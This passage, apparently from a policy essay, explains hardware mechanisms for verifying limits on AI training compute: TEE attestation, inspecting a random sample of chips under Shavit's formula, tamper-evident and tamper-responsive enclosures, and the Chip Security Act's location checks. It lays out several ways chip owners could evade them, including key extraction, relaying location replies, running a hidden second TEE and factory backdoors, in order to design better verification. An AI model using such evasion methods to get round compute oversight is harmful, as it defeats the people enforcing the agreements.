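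Gloria Z, who wrote the 2026 post during a fellowship at MIRI and speaks only for herself, raises a problem that better chips alone would not solve. Every attestation depends on the manufacturer vouching for the chip's key, so anyone who controls the manufacturer's own key can produce valid attestations for any software, even without a chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so in a treaty between the United States and China, China would have to believe that these companies had never helped the US government cheat.

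Neither side could settle the matter by examining the chips. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem, because outsiders cannot see the design or the manufacturing. Publishing the design, as projects such as OpenTitan do for security components, would help, but a buyer would still have to check that the factory had followed it. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the methods for checking this and found that none gives enough protection by itself.

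Gloria Z is still fairly optimistic and describes the security problems as "numerous and fixable". Companies already sell private AI services built on TEEs, so they have a commercial reason to fix the flaws. The exceptions are the manufacturers' keys, for which no settled solution exists, and the problem of accounting for all of a data centre's computing power. For example, an operator could run an approved model inside one TEE and a forbidden model inside another on the same machine. The TEE running the approved model would still send accurate attestations, because it cannot detect the other one. A more tamper-resistant chip would not prevent this, because the operator would not have tampered with anything.

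## Is it enough to detect tampering instead of preventing it?

Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two devices designed to withstand a Class III attacker with unsupervised access, and both came from nuclear arms control. One, a missile sensor for the SALT II treaty, was never deployed. The other was a package of seismometers used to detect forbidden nuclear tests.

The country that hosts the seismometers controls the ground around them and may want to falsify their readings. Engineers therefore fit them in a steel tube, put the tube in a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. The package is so solid that the seismometers themselves would probably pick up any attempt to reach them. Inspectors also visit without warning. The host might still break in, but it would run a real risk of being caught.

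Nuclear weapons need stronger protection, because detecting a theft does not stop the thief from using the bomb. Anderson and Kuhn pieced together from open sources how the United States protects its own weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis, officials worried that a local commander might fire without permission, or that an ally might seize the American weapons on its soil. President Kennedy ordered that the 7,000 weapons then in other countries be put under firm control or removed, and officials proposed a code lock for every bomb. The early locks had the same weakness as the bank's security module: a maintenance engineer who exposed the lock might learn the code, so only a small batch of warheads shared each code.

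In large weapons, engineers bury the lock deep in the core. Weapons small enough for a soldier to carry have no room for this, so they are kept in containers that detect intrusion. In both cases, breaking in triggers mechanisms that ruin the weapon, and destroying the code always has priority. The designers assume that a thief will sacrifice several bombs to get one that works. In one test, they blew up a device that held unlock codes and found that chip fragments a millimetre across survived, so programmers split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart. Soldiers still guard the weapons in addition to these protections.

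Anderson and Kuhn tentatively draw two rules from these cases. If the aim is only to have some chance of detecting tampering, the owner can have unsupervised access, provided the construction is massive and inspectors can make surprise visits. To be nearly certain of not losing a key, "we had better use explosives and we had better also guard the device".

A limit on AI training looks more like the test ban, because it can work if violators expect to get caught. Secret model weights are more like the firing code, because detecting tampering after someone has copied them doesn't make them secret again.

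### Inspecting a sample of chips

Shavit applies the test-ban approach to AI chips. At random moments, each chip's firmware would save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and record the snapshot's fingerprint. The chip's owner would later have to produce records of a training run that explain the snapshot, and inspectors could check whether that run broke the rules.

An owner with physical access could tamper with the firmware, so inspectors would also examine a random sample of the chips. They would check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Owners who do not want inspectors in their data centres could send the selected servers to a neutral site.

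The number of chips to inspect follows from a short formula:

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)] × (*Tₘ* ÷ *T*), where *q* = (*H* ÷ *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fTₘ*))

- *s* is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- *p* is the desired probability of catching a forbidden run.
- *H* is the number of operations above which the rules apply.
- *a* is the number of operations one chip can do in a day.
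- *T* is the length of the run in days.
- *C* is the number of chips the owner has.
- *Tₘ* is the length of the monitoring period in days.
- *f* is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.

The quantity *q*, added here to make the formula easier to read, is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence. The first part is the share of the owner's chips that the run needs, and the second is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. Snapshots from the first *H* operations prove nothing, because the owner could have stopped there. The formula therefore applies to runs of at least 2*H* operations and counts only evidence from the second half.

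Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and the threshold is 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, Shavit's estimate for a model with 280 billion parameters. One chip does 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so reaching the threshold in 30 days takes about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. At 0.1 snapshots a day, 95% of those chips save at least one within 30 days, which makes *q* about 3.6%. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of catching the run then have to examine 63 chips a month. Shavit's table gives 771 a year, or about 64 a month.

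This calculation assumes that the logs are accurate. Suppose the owner altered all 3,800 chips so that they saved nothing, and that inspectors notice only half of the altered chips they examine. Shavit gives no figure for this case, but replacing the 95% in the formula with 50% raises the number of chips to inspect to about 120 a month. If inspectors noticed only one altered chip in ten, they would need to inspect about 600. The scheme's main attraction is that inspectors can miss most of the altered chips they examine and still catch the owner.

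The scheme fails if an attack leaves no mark, however many chips inspectors examine. The memory-bus attacks of 2025 are a concern because an owner might be able to remove the extra circuit before an inspection.

Smaller runs also make the inspectors' job harder. They use a smaller share of the chips, so a random sample is less likely to include one of them. Shavit's figures for an owner with 100,000 chips show how fast the work grows:

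| Threshold (operations) | Model of that size | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Projected, 1 trillion parameters | 60 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | Projected, 280 billion parameters | 771 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2,980 |
| 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 24,300 |

By the same formula, the threshold of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty would require about 7,600 inspections a year, or one chip in thirteen.

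An owner gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more chances to pick each one. Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, but an international body could counter this by treating all the world's chips as one pool. Shavit estimates that such a body could catch runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere with 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. More or faster chips would require more inspectors.

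Inspectors also need a complete list of chips to sample from, and when Shavit wrote, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features. Nobody had found a reliable way to tell a genuine training record from a forged one, either.

### Sealing the chips

The seismometers could sit in concrete because they needed little cooling or maintenance, but AI chips need a lot of both. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines what could replace the concrete. Their proposal, *flexHEG*, adds a small processor that checks what an AI chip is doing and a secure enclosure that protects the chip and processor from tampering.

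A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if the owner only has to prove what the chips did in the past. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. People can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but it would probably be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without being discovered. Data centres typically have cameras already, but these belong to the owner, so inspectors would need their own cameras or a way to trust the owner's recordings.

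Promises about future use need a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an owner who no longer minded discovery could otherwise disable the checking processor and keep using the chip. One design runs a fine conductor back and forth through the enclosure wall and measures its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts through. Like many banks' security modules, it needs a battery. The enclosure can respond by erasing keys, but that may not stop the chip from computing, so Petrie and Aarne also consider ways to destroy the chip. Capacitors could send a surge of voltage through it, or a small charge of nanothermite could burn it. Nanothermite is probably the closest a data centre would come to using the explosives that Anderson and Kuhn discuss.

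An enclosure could also work without a battery by deriving a key from tiny irregularities in its wall, so that cutting the wall destroyed the key. Losing the key would stop the chip from working only if the key were needed to decrypt something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. An attacker who got one decrypted copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every chip, which makes the firmware a universal secret like those in the pay-TV cards.

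#### One chip or a whole rack?

An enclosure can surround a single chip, a whole rack of them or anything in between. At the scale of a chip, an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam to reach the protected circuits. However, Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so an enclosure between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure too, air or liquid has to cross the boundary, and an attacker could get in through any opening. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that blocks any straight path for a probe, or keeping the liquid inside in a closed loop that transfers its heat to a second loop outside.

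A rack-sized enclosure is easier to design and can fit standard equipment, but one successful break-in exposes every chip inside. The enclosure also makes repairs difficult, because ideally nobody should open it once it is sealed. If each chip had a 1% chance of failing in a year, a rack of 72 would have about an even chance of at least one failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so the rack can keep working after a few chips fail.

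False alarms discouraged smartcard programmers from using sensors, and they would cost far more with an enclosure that destroys AI chips. Destroying a rack of 72 chips by mistake would cost the owner more than $2 million at $30,000 a chip. Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms among their design goals, but nobody has yet shown that an enclosure for AI chips can achieve this. A false alarm from a tamper-evident seal does much less harm, because it leads to an argument or a closer inspection and the chips keep working.

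The best existing enclosures protect devices that are much smaller and cooler than AI chips. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, that are rated at level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for security modules. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although attackers did break an older IBM module. The makers publish little about how the protection works, so the lack of known attacks is weaker evidence of security than it would be after the open, hostile review that Anderson and Kuhn wanted. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, but find it hard to estimate how much breaking each additional device would cost.

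### Who would be deterred?

That cost per device is central to Ansari's case for making tamper evidence the standard. Ansari argues that protection against companies and well-funded criminals only has to make cheating cost more than obeying the rules. States can afford to open and alter individual chips in specialised laboratories, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive even for them, and each altered chip would give inspectors another chance to detect the tampering. Ansari compares this approach to that of the IAEA, which cannot stop a country from diverting nuclear material but has a good chance of discovering it.

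The argument is persuasive for attacks that require work on every chip. It is weaker for cheap attacks that an owner can repeat quickly, and it does not cover sabotage at the factory, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. If someone added a backdoor to a whole production run, an inspector would find no broken seals and no chip that differed from the others. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the checking processor so that outsiders can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

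Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but says on-chip counters that measure computation still need research. Ansari also cites Brundage and colleagues, however, who considered the most demanding kind of audit not yet feasible. Such an audit would include short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips.

Detection also comes after the fact. Shavit's inspectors aim to catch a training run within a month after it ends, but by then the model exists and its owner may have copied the weights. They could catch it earlier by setting their own threshold below the legal one, but halving the threshold roughly doubles the number of inspections. When the weights themselves are the secret, a developer who finds a broken seal learns of the theft but can't undo it.

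Inspectors also need the owner's cooperation. Shavit assumes a covert adversary, one that wants to avoid getting caught, and treats a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. This gives the owner a reason to cooperate only if someone is willing and able to impose a penalty. Russia used to allow random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties because it wanted assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. A government that has decided to abandon an agreement has no such reason to cooperate, and its chips would go on working if they were protected only by tamper-evident seals.

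### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to adopting a simpler form of checking, aimed at smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they are in a forbidden country. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. As of 4 December Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

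According to Newsroom America, the bill as drafted allows for inspections of facilities, attestations by companies or location signals from the chips. An attestation here is a company's own statement without cryptographic support, so it is weak evidence when the company itself is under suspicion.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the Act that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the Act becomes law to impose the requirement, and lets the department choose the method. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The seismometers' protection and Shavit's formula both depend on the owner not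 knowing when they will come.

Location signals are the most contested option. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. At the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

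The method that Ansari describes measures how long a chip takes to reply. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

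A quick reply is good evidence that the chip's key is nearby, but it shows the chip's location only if the key is still inside the chip. An owner who had extracted the key could leave it on a cheap computer in Singapore and ship the chip elsewhere. A slow reply proves much less, since the cause may be a poor connection, and a chip that does not reply may be smuggled, broken or switched off. Inspectors would have to visit to find out which.

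Even a correct location does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in another country, and the chips there would pass every location check. Congress is dealing with that problem separately in the AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package.
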